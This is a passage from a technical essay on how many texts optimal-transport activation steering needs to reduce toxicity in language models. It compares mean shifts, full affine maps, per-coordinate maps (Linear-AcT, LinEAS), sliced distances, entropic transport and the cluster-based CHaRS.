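The formula for A requires the inverse square root of Σ_P. Since n texts span at most n − 1 directions around their mean, the sample covariance has zero variance along at least 1,605 of the 2,304 directions when estimated from 700 texts, and at least 2,273 when estimated from 32. The inverse square root would divide by zero along each of these directions, so inverting the sample covariance takes at least d + 1 texts, or 2,305.

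Even the directions with positive sample variance are misleading. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the non-zero eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread between about (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With 700 texts, they range from about 0.7 to 7.9, although the true values are all 1. With 4,608 texts, the matrix is invertible, but its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.09, so the inverse square root stretches that direction by a factor of 3.4.

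Flamary and colleagues proved an error bound for the fitted map. With n samples per side, constants and a term for the confidence level left out, the average distance between T̂(x) and T₀(x) is at most

√(r(Σ_P)/n) · √r(Σ_P),

or the same expression with Σ_Q under the first root if that is larger. They describe the resulting rate, n^(−1/2), as dimension-free. The exponent indeed does not depend on d, but the theorem also assumes that all variances lie between two positive constants c and C. The effective rank is then at least (c/C) · d, so the bound still grows in proportion to d. If all variances are 1 and n = d, it equals √d, or 48, which is also the typical distance of an activation from its mean.

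When P and Q are both standard Gaussians and n is much larger than d, Â differs from the identity, to first order, by half the difference between the two sample covariances. This adds d(d + 1)/(2n) to the expected squared error, and the means add 2d/n. At d = 2,304, the total is about 2.66 million divided by n. Matching the accuracy of a shift fitted on 700 texts per side would take about 400,000 texts per side.

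If non-toxic activations have 10 percent more spread, as in the last example, a mean shift cannot remove the approximation error of 23. The full affine map becomes better only at roughly 140,000 texts per side, because with fewer texts its estimation error exceeds the error it corrects.

### Exact interpolation

If a developer fits a general affine map on a few hundred texts, it is guaranteed to work perfectly on those texts.

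Take source points x₀, …, x_k with k ≤ d, in general position, which here means that the differences x₁ − x₀, …, x_k − x₀ are linearly independent. Choose any targets y₀, …, y_k. A linear map can take arbitrary values on linearly independent vectors, so there is a matrix B with B(x_i − x₀) = y_i − y₀ for every i from 1 to k. The affine map

T(x) = y₀ + B(x − x₀)

then sends each x_i to y_i exactly.

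With d = 2,304, the result holds for up to 2,305 source texts. The targets can be non-toxic activations in any order, activations of unrelated texts, or random numbers. A perfect match on the fitting texts is therefore no evidence that the map has captured anything about toxicity.

The fit also leaves B undetermined along every direction that the source texts do not span. When all variances equal 1, these directions contain 70 percent of a new activation's squared length with 700 fitting texts, and 99 percent with 32. The fitting software alone determines what the map does to that part. For example, the solution with the smallest entries sets it to zero, which deletes most of the content of new texts. Singh and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in mean matching. When the source covariance is singular, any matrix that leaves the observed directions unchanged is as good as a pure shift on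 the source distribution.

The proof does not apply to symmetric matrices such as A, because they cannot fit every set of targets. But once there are enough texts to invert the source covariance, the fitted Gaussian map reproduces the target sample's mean and covariance by construction, so comparing these statistics on the fitting texts is equally uninformative.

### Shrinking the covariance

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which gives every direction a positive variance by replacing the sample covariance Σ̂ with a weighted average (1 − α)Σ̂ + αI, where I is the identity matrix. Flamary and colleagues used α = 10^(−6) on image data. Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, lists similar terms of 10^(−5) for reducing bias and 10^(−7) for reducing toxicity in the affine steering experiments.

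Such tiny values prevent division by zero but do little about sampling noise. Suppose the target sample has variance 1 along a direction in which the source sample does not vary. With α = 10^(−6), the fitted map stretches that direction by a factor of about 1,000. Any new toxic text that varies along that direction will land far outside the normal range.

The best α is often much larger. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method, aims to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. For Gaussian data with 2,304 directions, half with variance 0.5 and half with variance 1.5, the best weight on the identity by this measure is 93 percent with 700 texts and 8 percent with 100,000. Less shrinkage is needed when the variances are more unequal. If they fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the best weight on an identity matrix scaled to the average variance is about 6 percent with 700 texts.

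Heavy shrinkage brings the affine map close to a mean shift. If the developer replaces both covariances with the same multiple of the identity, A is the identity and the map only adds the difference of means. So when there are few texts and no dominant directions, a well-regularized affine map gains little over mean matching.

Classical shrinkage also leaves the eigenvectors of the sample covariance unchanged, although they are noisy too. In *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation*, Chalvidal, Coeurdoux and Vanden-Eijnden (2026) try to correct both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors. They train a neural network to transform random noise gradually into the observed sample, and stop training early. A fully trained network would reproduce the sample covariance, errors included, but stopping early smooths the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. On brain-imaging data with twice as many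 coordinates as samples, the resulting estimate predicted new data better than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Steering is a harder case, since a layer of Gemma-2-2B has 3.3 coordinates per text with 700 texts, and 72 per text with 32.

### Affine steering in practice

Singh and colleagues tested mean matching against the full affine map on three tasks. In one, a classifier predicts a person's profession from the activation of a short biography, and its accuracy differs between men and women. To reduce this gap, they steered the activations of men's biographies towards those of women's. For Llama 2 7B, they first used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to 768 dimensions, which cuts the number of values in each covariance matrix from about 8.4 million to 295,000. The gap, measured as the root mean square over 28 professions, was 0.143 without steering, 0.139 with mean matching and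 0.085 with the affine map. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its original 78.6 percent.

The covariance mattered here. After the affine edit, about 52 percent of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender label, as expected by chance. After mean matching, biographies of the same gender still clustered more than expected by chance.

Correcting the covariance did not help in the second task, which measured how much a sentiment classifier's accuracy depended on a tweet's dialect. Singh and colleagues varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were linked in the training data. Both edits reduced the gap between dialects by similar amounts, and mean matching left the smaller gap in seven of the ten settings.

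For toxicity, they fitted both edits on labelled comments and applied them to the last hidden layer of GPT-2 large at every generated token as the model continued 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The selective versions edit an activation only if it is closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The table gives the model's own perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

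| Edit | Toxicity probability | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 22.6 |
| Shift, selective | 0.16 | 22.7 |
| Affine map, selective | 0.09 | 24.2 |
| Shift, all activations | 0.11 | 23.7 |
| Affine map, all activations | 0.03 | 54.0 |

The affine map reduced toxicity more in both versions, but applying it everywhere more than doubled the perplexity. The two-coordinate example suggests why. A multiplies the difference between the coordinates by 3, which is right for toxic text. In non-toxic text, the variance of this difference is already correct, and the map makes that variance nine times too large. A shift moves every activation by the same amount, whereas the displacement from an affine map, and the effect of any error in its matrix, grow with distance from the source mean. The affine map therefore depends more on correctly identifying which activations to edit.

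A similar approach works for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions in any order instead of left to right. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* fits an affine map that matches the means and covariances of averaged activations, and reports gains of 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points in instruction-following accuracy on three such models. A developer would have to compare the map with a mean shift fitted on the same prompts to learn how much of such a gain comes from matching covariances.

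*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a toy experiment by Krasheninnikov and Krueger in which steering functions with more parameters could perform better but needed more data. The calculations above suggest that, at a width of 2,304, the full affine map requires nearly 600 times as many texts as a shift to reach the same estimation error when all variances are equal. The ratio is much smaller if a few directions contain most of the variance, or if the developer first reduces the dimension as Singh and colleagues did.

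## Maps fitted one coordinate or one direction at a time

A full affine map takes a lot of data to fit because it has millions of values describing how coordinates interact. If developers drop those values, they only need to estimate a separate one-dimensional transport map for each coordinate, which is easy.

### Matching quantiles

In one dimension, the optimal map matches percentiles. Let F(x) be the share of toxic values at or below x, and let G(y) be the same for non-toxic values. Then

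T₀(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)).

With n samples per side, the plug-in version only requires sorting. It sends the smallest toxic value to the smallest non-toxic one, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on.

The W1 distance between a sample and its distribution is the area between their cumulative curves, F_n and F. F_n(x) is the average of n yes-or-no outcomes, so its expected distance from F(x) is at most √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), which never exceeds 1/(2√n). For values between 0 and 1, the expected W1 distance is therefore at most 1/(2√n), or about 0.09 for 32 texts and 0.02 for 700.

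W2 can converge more slowly if the values form separate groups. Suppose half the values are 0 and half are 1. With 700 samples, the estimated share of 1s is typically off by 2 percentage points, so W1 is 0.02, but W2 is its square root, 0.14. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most coordinates of the activations they examined have a single peak, so this case is less of a concern. They leave distributions with several peaks to future work.

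### Activation Transport

The main version of Activation Transport, called Linear-AcT, replaces the quantile map with a straight line. Storing a full quantile function for each of 119,808 coordinates would take much more memory than storing a scale and a shift. The procedure at one layer is as follows:

1. Run n toxic and n non-toxic texts through the model, and average each coordinate over the tokens of each text.
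2. For each coordinate, sort the toxic values a₁ ≤ … ≤ a_n and the non-toxic values b₁ ≤ … ≤ b_n.
3. Choose the scale ω and the shift β that minimize the sum of (b_i − ωa_i − β)².
4. When suppressing a concept, apply the map only to values between a₁ and a_n.

The method then recomputes the activations with this layer's edit in place and moves on to the next layer.

The least-squares solution takes two steps. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, where m_a and m_b are the two averages. Substituting this leaves the sum of (b̃_i − ωã_i)², where the tilde marks values with their average subtracted. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

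ω = Σ ã_i b̃_i / Σ ã_i².

The November 2024 preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues mistakenly has Σ b̃_i² in the denominator, and the version published in 2025 corrects this. If toxic values have a standard deviation of 2 and non-toxic values have a standard deviation of 1, the correct slope is about 0.5, but the preprint's formula gives about 2. An edit using that formula would double the spread of the toxic values instead of halving it.

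The correct slope equals the ratio of the two standard deviations times the correlation between the sorted lists. This correlation is below 1 (about 0.97 for two Gaussian samples of 32 values each, and above 0.99 for samples of 700), so the fitted map gives the steered values slightly too little spread.

Restricting the edit to the observed range protects against extrapolation, but it creates jumps. In the bell-curve example, the true map is x/2 + 3 and toxic values have a standard deviation of 2. The smallest of 700 toxic values is typically about −6.3. The map sends it to about −0.2, but a new value slightly below it stays unchanged, far outside the non-toxic range.

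A new value falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1). If a map edits only values inside the observed range, then at a width of 2,304 it leaves about 7 coordinates per text unedited with 700 fitting texts, and about 140 with 32. The share is probably larger in practice, because the method fits on averages over tokens but edits each token separately, and single tokens vary more than averages. If each text has 50 tokens, any two of which have a correlation of 0.2, about 14 percent of single-token values lie outside the range of 700 averages. Even so, Rodríguez and colleagues found that limiting Linear-AcT's edits to the observed range reduced toxicity the most among the settings that raised perplexity by less than 1. Editing every value raised perplexity more.

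Fitting the maps one layer at a time, instead of all at once on unedited activations, helped only slightly. On Gemma-2-2B it lowered the share of toxic continuations from 0.65 to 0.56 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### What the scale adds

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested Mean-AcT, which keeps ω at 1 and adds only the difference of means. In each of five runs, they had each model continue 1,000 prompts known to elicit toxic text and used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia sentences.

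| Edit | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| ITI | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |

The two versions of Activation Transport differed by one toxic text in 5,000 continuations, so the scale had no measurable effect on toxicity, but it raised perplexity by a further 0.58. On Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 5.80 percent to 1.38 percent with Mean-AcT and 1.35 percent with Linear-AcT.

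The scale did matter for making Gemma-2-2B write about a given concept, such as football or clouds. Rodríguez and colleagues varied the strength λ of the edit, which replaces x with (1 − λ)x + λT(x). With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, and a judge model found it in 87 percent of the texts at that strength. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5. At a strength of 5, ITI, which like Mean-AcT adds a constant vector, did about as well as Linear-AcT. So the scale mainly removed the need to tune the strength.

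Linear-AcT also did slightly better than Mean-AcT on two other measures. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, Linear-AcT raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 21.1 to 26.0 percent, while Mean-AcT raised it to 25.1 percent. Texts generated with Linear-AcT were also slightly more varied.

### Fitting all layers together

Linear end-to-end activation steering (LinEAS), the method that Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, uses the same kind of map but trains the maps at all layers jointly. At each training step, it runs the toxic texts through the steered model and compares their activations with those of the non-toxic texts in the unedited model. The loss at one layer is

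Δ = (1/n) Σ_j Σ_i (u_ij − v_ij)²,

where u_ij and v_ij are the i-th smallest steered and non-toxic values of coordinate j. This is the sum of the squared one-dimensional W2 distances over all coordinates. Adding up the layers gives the total loss, and gradient descent adjusts every scale and shift to reduce it. An edit at an early layer therefore takes account of its effects on later ones.

The loss can include a sparsity penalty. After each gradient step, the method moves every shift towards 0 and every scale towards 1 by a fixed amount, stopping at those values if the step would overshoot. Coordinates that contribute little end up unedited, and a second penalty can switch off whole layers. On Qwen-7B, restricting the edit to about 1 percent of the coordinates preserved its effect on toxicity and improved perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

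The 2025 preprint gives results for only two sample sizes, 32 and 1,024 sentences per side. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a set of 2,546 difficult prompts. In each pair of numbers, the result for the smaller sample comes first.

| Model | No edit | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.4 | 7.2 → 2.7 | 7.8 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 3.5 |
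| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 15.2 → 10.7 | 11.1 → 9.4 | 12.1 → 9.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 18.2 → 15.5 | 13.9 → 11.6 | 12.7 → 12.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 20.7 → 18.2 | 16.0 → 13.6 | 15.4 → 13.9 |

With 32 sentences, LinEAS did best on three of the four models. On Gemma-2-2B it came close to a reinforcement learning baseline (3.5 percent) that used the evaluation's toxicity classifier as its reward and took ten times as long to train. With 1,024 sentences, LinEAS did not have the lowest toxicity on any model, although the preprint's caption reports a large lead. Joint training may therefore help mostly when data are scarce.

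With 32 times as much data, toxicity under Linear-AcT fell by only 15 to 22 percent. That much extra data should have removed most of the toxicity caused by sampling error, so most of the remaining toxicity must have another cause, such as the simplicity of the maps.

Sampling error is easier to see in the perplexities. The Wikipedia sentences are the same in every run, so the perplexity varies only if the fitted map does. For Linear-AcT, the standard deviation of the perplexity across runs was 0.03 to 0.16 when the map was fitted on 32 sentences and 0.01 to 0.04 when it was fitted on 1,024. It fell by a factor of three to five on each model, roughly in line with the factor of 5.7 that the n^(−1/2) rate predicts. These figures are rough because each setting had only four runs.

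A map fitted on 32 sentences can also increase the toxicity it was meant to reduce. When Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues applied Linear-AcT to the normalization layers of DeepSeek-7B instead of the attention outputs, toxicity rose from 18.6 to 24.3 percent. LinEAS reduced toxicity to 12.1 percent at the same layers.

Combining two Linear-AcT maps, each fitted to introduce a different concept, also worked poorly. The second map then receives activations unlike those it was fitted on. Single Linear-AcT maps produced their concept in 82 percent of texts, but pairs produced both concepts in 1.3 percent. Single LinEAS maps produced their concept in 73 percent of texts, and pairs produced both in up to 19 percent.

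The plain mean shift did better in a later comparison than in the LinEAS preprint. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, fitted several methods on 32 sentences per side and tuned the strength of each to minimize toxicity, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 5 percent and MMLU accuracy to fall by at most 3 percent. Adding the difference of means left less toxicity than LinEAS on Gemma-2-2B (4.5 against 6.5 percent) and Qwen 2.5 7B (14.2 against 15.6 percent), but more on Qwen 2.5 1.5B (13.7 against 9.8 percent). In the LinEAS preprint, the same shift, applied at all layers with a fixed strength of 1, had cut Gemma-2-2B's MMLU accuracy to 27 percent. Much of the apparent weakness of mean shifts may therefore come from using the wrong strength.

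Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues gained more by changing where the edit applies than by changing its form. They multiplied each edit by a classifier's estimated probability that the token is toxic, which lowered toxicity for both methods on all three models. For LinEAS on Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell from 6.5 to 2.3 percent.

### Small errors in many coordinates

Fitting each coordinate separately makes each error small, but the errors add up over thousands of coordinates. If toxic and non-toxic activations both follow the standard Gaussian, the two sample means contribute 2/n to the fitted map's expected squared error in each coordinate, and the scale contributes about 1/n. Over d coordinates, the total is about 3d/n. Correlations between coordinates would not change this total, because it is the sum of the expected squared errors in each coordinate.

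| Kind of map | 32 texts per side | 700 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 144 | 6.6 | 0.05 |
| Scale and shift of each coordinate | 216 | 9.9 | 0.07 |
| Full affine map | cannot be fitted | cannot be fitted | 27 |

With 32 texts, the map is off by about 0.3 standard deviations in a typical coordinate but by nearly 15 in total, while a typical activation is 48 from the mean. The error grows in proportion to the dimension, not exponentially, so more data reduces it at the usual rate.

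Whether the scale is worth fitting depends on how much the spreads differ. In the earlier example, where non-toxic activations have 10 percent more spread, adding a scale reduces the total error once there are about 140 texts per side, compared with about 140,000 for the full affine map. With 32 texts, the shift alone still has a lower total squared error, about 180 compared with 260 for the shift and scale together.

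The training loss of LinEAS contains the same noise. When the activations for two sets of 32 texts come from the same Gaussian, no edit is needed, but the loss at one layer is still about 350. A scale and a shift per coordinate can remove about 60 percent of this loss by fitting chance differences between the sets. That may be why Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues found that training for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 gradually damaged the model's general performance.

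Editing only a few coordinates reduces the error if the real differences are confined to them. If only 23 of the 2,304 coordinates needed editing and the developer knew which ones, the squared error with 32 texts would be about 2 instead of 216. Finding them requires a threshold high enough to exclude chance differences in all the others. For a mean shift, that threshold is about four standard errors, which with 32 texts is about one standard deviation of the coordinate.

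The true shift of length 12 from the earlier examples moves each coordinate by 2.5 standard deviations if it is spread evenly over 23 coordinates, well above the threshold. If it is spread evenly over all 2,304, it moves each by only 0.25, and a sparse method would discard nearly all of it. The Qwen-7B result suggests that changing a few coordinates can be enough to reduce toxicity, but it doesn't show that the two distributions match in the other 99 percent of coordinates.

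### What separate coordinates miss

No amount of data lets a map fitted one coordinate at a time correct errors in how coordinates vary together. In the earlier example, anger and references to a group of people have a correlation of 0.8 in toxic text and −0.8 in non-toxic text. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both, so Linear-AcT learns ω = 1 and β = 0 and changes nothing.

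The distributions are nevertheless far apart. Along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, the variance is 1.8 in toxic text and 0.2 in non-toxic text, and along the other diagonal the two values are swapped. The optimal map corrects each diagonal separately, so

W2² = 2(√1.8 − √0.2)² = 1.6,

and W2 is about 1.26. If all 2,304 coordinates formed such pairs, W2 would be about 43, while a plot of any single coordinate would show a perfect match. Such plots are among the evidence that Rodríguez and colleagues give for Linear-AcT.

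Reversing the sign of the second coordinate would turn P into Q exactly. Linear-AcT never reverses a sign, because sorting both lists always gives a slope of at least zero. The reversal would also move activations by an average squared distance of 4, when 1.6 is enough, and would presumably turn calm texts into angry ones.

Joint training can partly detect the problem. The sum of the two coordinates has a different spread in toxic and non-toxic text, so if a later layer responds to that sum, the LinEAS loss at that layer is positive. The available edits are still limited, though, because multiplying both coordinates by 1/3 would correct the sum's spread but give each coordinate the wrong spread.

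### Random directions and the worst direction

One can compare two distributions along any direction, not just the coordinate axes. Projecting both samples onto a unit vector θ gives two lists of numbers, and sorting the lists gives the one-dimensional W2 distance between them. The sliced Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared distance over all directions. The max-sliced distance is the largest one-dimensional distance over all directions.

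The sliced and max-sliced distances are 0 only if P and Q are equal, because the projections onto all directions together determine a distribution. Projections onto the axes alone are not enough. In the correlation example, the distance along the axes is 0, even though the sliced distance is 0.61 and the max-sliced distance is 0.89.

The sliced distance is also easy to estimate. Each projection is one-dimensional, so its W1 error falls as n^(−1/2), and averaging over directions cannot worsen the rate. The max-sliced distance is Wasserstein projection pursuit with k = 1, so its error includes the √(d/n) term for searching over directions.

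A distance whose estimate converges quickly with sample size may still fail to detect the difference that matters. The table compares the standard Gaussian in 2,304 dimensions with three alternatives. The axis column is the square root of the LinEAS loss at one layer. The last row gives the values that two samples of 700 from the same Gaussian would produce.

| Difference | Axes | Sliced | Max-sliced | W2 |
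|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of length 10 | 10 | 0.21 | 10 | 10 |
| Each coordinate +1 or −1 at random | 30.5 | 0.0003 | 0.64 | 30.5 |
| One pair with correlation 0.8 in P and −0.8 in Q | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| None (700 samples per side) | 4.5 | 0.09 | at least 2.6 | 66 |

The sliced distance detects the shift but practically nothing else. A random direction mixes all 2,304 coordinates, and such mixtures are nearly Gaussian even when the individual coordinates are not. A difference confined to two coordinates almost disappears in the average. MMD with a wide kernel has the same weakness.

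Slicing along the axes therefore gives a weaker guarantee, but it isn't always less sensitive. For the random signs, it recovers the whole distance using 700 texts, because the coordinates are independent and the difference appears in each one.

The max-sliced distance would reveal the correlated pair only with tens of thousands of texts. A developer who instead compared the correlations of all 2.65 million pairs of coordinates would find the pair with 32 texts per side, since the difference is about eight standard errors. This test needs fewer texts because it assumes that the difference is a strong correlation between two coordinates.

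Training on the full distance does not necessarily improve results. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which restates the LinEAS method, reports that training on a sum of one-dimensional distances gave a more robust loss and better results than training on Sinkhorn divergences, which use regularized transport to compare all coordinates jointly.

### When matching coordinates is enough

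Coordinate-wise matching estimates the optimal map when the coordinates depend on one another in the same way in toxic and non-toxic text, meaning that the two distributions would be identical if every value were replaced by its percentile within its own class. Matching the quantiles of each coordinate then turns P into Q. This map is also the gradient of a convex function, because each output coordinate is a non-decreasing function of the corresponding input coordinate alone, so it is optimal by Brenier's theorem. The exponential lower bounds do not apply in this case, because the artificial distributions used to prove them violate the condition.

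Outside this case, the method converges to a map other than T₀. In the correlation example, it leaves activations unchanged, with an average squared error of 1.6 relative to T₀. Another coordinate-wise map, which multiplies both coordinates by 0.6, would reduce the error to 1.28 but make each coordinate's distribution too narrow. So coordinate-wise methods avoid the curse of dimensionality by estimating a different map, and the lower bounds for estimating T₀ still hold.

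A developer can check how much this change matters by replacing every value with its percentile within its own class, using one set of texts to define the percentiles, and then training a classifier on other texts to distinguish toxic from non-toxic activations using only these percentiles. If the classifier succeeds on texts it was not trained on, and the percentiles come from enough texts to be accurate, the two classes differ in how their coordinates vary together, and coordinate-wise matching cannot remove that difference.

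## Entropic and clustered transport

Coordinate-wise maps need little data because they ignore how coordinates vary together. Entropic transport instead uses the full distance between activations and simplifies the problem by penalizing couplings that are too concentrated. Several recent steering methods use it, usually after grouping activations into clusters.

### The entropic problem

Entropic transport looks for the coupling γ of P and Q that minimizes

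∫ ‖x − y‖² dγ(x, y) + ε · KL(γ | P ⊗ Q).

Here P ⊗ Q is the independent coupling, which spreads the mass of every source point over all of Q in the same proportions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far γ is from this coupling. As ε increases from near zero, the solution moves from nearly the optimal coupling to nearly the independent one.

For n source points x_i and n target points y_j, setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraints on γ shows that the solution has the form

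γ_ij = u_i · exp(−‖x_i − y_j‖²/ε) · v_j.

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the positive numbers u_i and v_j. It first rescales every u_i so that each source point sends 1/n of the mass, then rescales every v_j so that each target point receives 1/n. The second step slightly changes the amounts the source points send, so the algorithm alternates between the two steps until both conditions hold.

The entropic map sends x to the average of its targets under this coupling:

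T_ε(x) = Σ_j y_j v_j exp(−‖x − y_j‖²/ε) / Σ_j v_j exp(−‖x − y_j‖²/ε).

Unlike a plain matching, the formula also applies to new activations.

In the two-point example, the optimal map sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. With ε = 1, the entropic coupling sends 73 percent of the mass at 0 to 2 and the rest to 3, so the entropic map sends 0 to 2.27 and, by symmetry, 1 to 2.73. With ε = 10, it sends 0 to 2.475 and 1 to 2.525. The steered values do not have the distribution Q for any positive ε, and as ε grows they approach 2.5, the mean of Q.

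### Sample size at a fixed ε

For a fixed ε, the curse of dimensionality disappears from the exponent. Aude Genevay and colleagues proved in 2019 that the error of the entropic transport cost, estimated from n samples per side, falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Their bound is of order

e^(κ/ε) · (1 + ε^(−⌊d/2⌋)) / √n,

where κ depends on the size of the region that contains the data. Gonzalo Mena and Jonathan Niles-Weed then replaced the exponential dependence on 1/ε with a power of about 5d/4. Austin Stromme lowered the power to k/2, where k is the smaller of the two intrinsic dimensions.

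González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme (2026), in *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport*, recover Stromme's bound and extend it to other penalties. They also show that the variance of the estimated cost is at most 4M²/n for every ε and every dimension, where M is the largest possible cost. Thus, ε and the dimension affect only the systematic error. As with the unregularized distance, estimates from repeated samples can agree closely but share the same systematic error.

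The constant still depends on the dimension k. Suppose the data fill a region about 1 across and ε = 0.1. Ignoring other constants, Stromme's bound is then 10^(k/2)/√n. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 10 million samples for k = 5 and 10^22 for k = 20.

The error avoids this growth when P consists of N separate points. For this case, González-Sanz and colleagues prove an error of order √(N/n) that does not depend on the dimension and does not increase as ε shrinks. This is encouraging for methods that replace a cloud of activations with a few cluster centres, although they must also estimate where the centres are. The constants are large enough that, with four points and 700 samples, the proven limit on the error is slightly larger than M, the largest possible cost.

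### What a large ε does to the map

A fast rate is useful only if the quantity it applies to is worth estimating. When P is the standard Gaussian in 2,304 dimensions and Q a shifted copy, the entropic coupling is Gaussian too, and minimizing the objective one coordinate at a time gives

T_ε(x) = m_Q + c · (x − m_P), where c = (√(ε² + 16) − ε)/4.

The entropic map moves the mean correctly but shrinks deviations from it by the factor c. The table's third column gives the resulting average squared error with unlimited data, and the last column gives a rough estimate of the total error on new texts when the map is fitted on 700 texts per side.

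| ε | Factor c | Error with unlimited data | Error with 700 texts per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 111 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2,210 | 2,200 |

For a given activation, the squared distances to the 700 targets differ by about 100, apart from differences that the v_j absorb. If ε is much smaller than that, nearly all the weight goes to one or a few targets, and the map is no better than nearest-neighbour matching. The weights start to spread over many targets only when ε is above about 27. At that value, c is 0.07, and even the ideal entropic map erases most of what distinguishes one text from another.

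With 700 texts, no value of ε brings the error much below 2,200. Sending every activation to the mean of Q gives an error of about 2,300, while adding the difference of means to each activation gives 6.6. Regularization therefore removes most of the random error here without producing a useful map. Data that vary mainly along a few directions would be easier, because the distances to different targets would differ more relative to the noise.

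Gaussian smoothing, a related remedy, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both distributions before comparing them. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed that for a fixed σ, the W1 error falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, with a constant that can grow exponentially with the dimension. In the Gaussian example, two sample points are about 68 apart, and the noise around different points starts to overlap substantially only when σ is near 20. The activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, so noise of that size would hide any difference in shape between the two distributions.

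### Letting ε shrink with the sample

A developer who wants the unregularized cost can reduce ε as the sample grows. A smaller ε lowers the regularization bias but raises the sampling error, so the developer has to balance the two.

The sharpest such result by González-Sanz and colleagues, from June 2026, replaces the KL penalty with a quadratic one. Where the entropic coupling gives every pair of points some mass, the quadratic penalty allows many pairs to have none. For squared distance as the cost, the systematic error in estimating the unregularized cost is at most of order

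ε^(−d/(2d+4))/√n + ε^(2/(d+2)).

The first term is the sampling error and the second is the regularization bias. They are equal when ε^((d+4)/(2d+4)) = n^(−1/2), which gives ε = n^(−(d+2)/(d+4)). Substituting this into either term gives the rate n^(−2/(d+4)).

The table evaluates both terms for 700 samples, leaving out constants.

| ε | Sampling error, d = 10 | Bias, d = 10 | Sampling error, d = 2,304 | Bias, d = 2,304 |
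|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.994 |

At d = 10, the sampling error and the bias both equal 0.39 when ε is about 0.004. At the width of Gemma-2-2B, the sampling error hardly depends on the dimension. The curse of dimensionality now affects the bias instead, and halving the bias would require an ε of about 10^(−347).

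With entropic regularization, the dimension k affects the sampling error rather than the bias. The bias is of order ε log(1/ε) in any dimension, while the sampling error is ε^(−k/2)/√n. Balancing the two gives an error of about n^(−1/(k+2)), which is 0.74 for 700 samples and k = 20. Values of ε are not comparable between the two penalties, so how steeply a method depends on ε does not by itself show which penalty is better.

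González-Sanz and colleagues point out that the rate n^(−2/(d+4)) is close to the minimax rate for this cost, n^(−2/d), so no estimator can do much better without assuming more about the distributions. Regularization is still useful for fast computation with Sinkhorn's algorithm and for estimating the regularized cost itself.

These results concern the transport cost, but steering requires a transport map. The entropic map is computed from two functions called potentials, the continuous counterparts of u and v. For distributions with well-behaved densities, González-Sanz and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated potentials by a constant times ε^(−(7d+4))/n. At d = 2,304, the exponent of 1/ε is 16,132.

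### Coupling clusters instead of texts

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* proposes a method of the same name, CHaRS, which applies entropic transport to cluster centres. The motivation is that toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenity, whose activations may need different shifts. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the source activations into K clusters with the k-means algorithm. Let μ_i be the centre of cluster i and p_i its share of the activations. Do the same for the target activations, with centres ν_j and shares q_j.
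2. Use Sinkhorn's algorithm to find an entropic coupling π between the two sets of centres.
3. Give each source cluster the shift D_i = b_i − μ_i, where b_i = Σ_j π_ij ν_j / p_i is the average centre to which the coupling sends it.
4. Move a new activation x by Σ_i w_i(x) D_i. The weights w_i(x) sum to 1 and are larger for bigger clusters and for clusters whose centres are closer to x.

Shifting activations avoids the collapse in the Gaussian example. If each cluster's weight is the same for every activation, all activations move by the same vector and keep their relative positions.

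*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* compares CHaRS with Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. Both methods edit the layers in sequence. The test follows the one Rodríguez and colleagues used for Linear-AcT.

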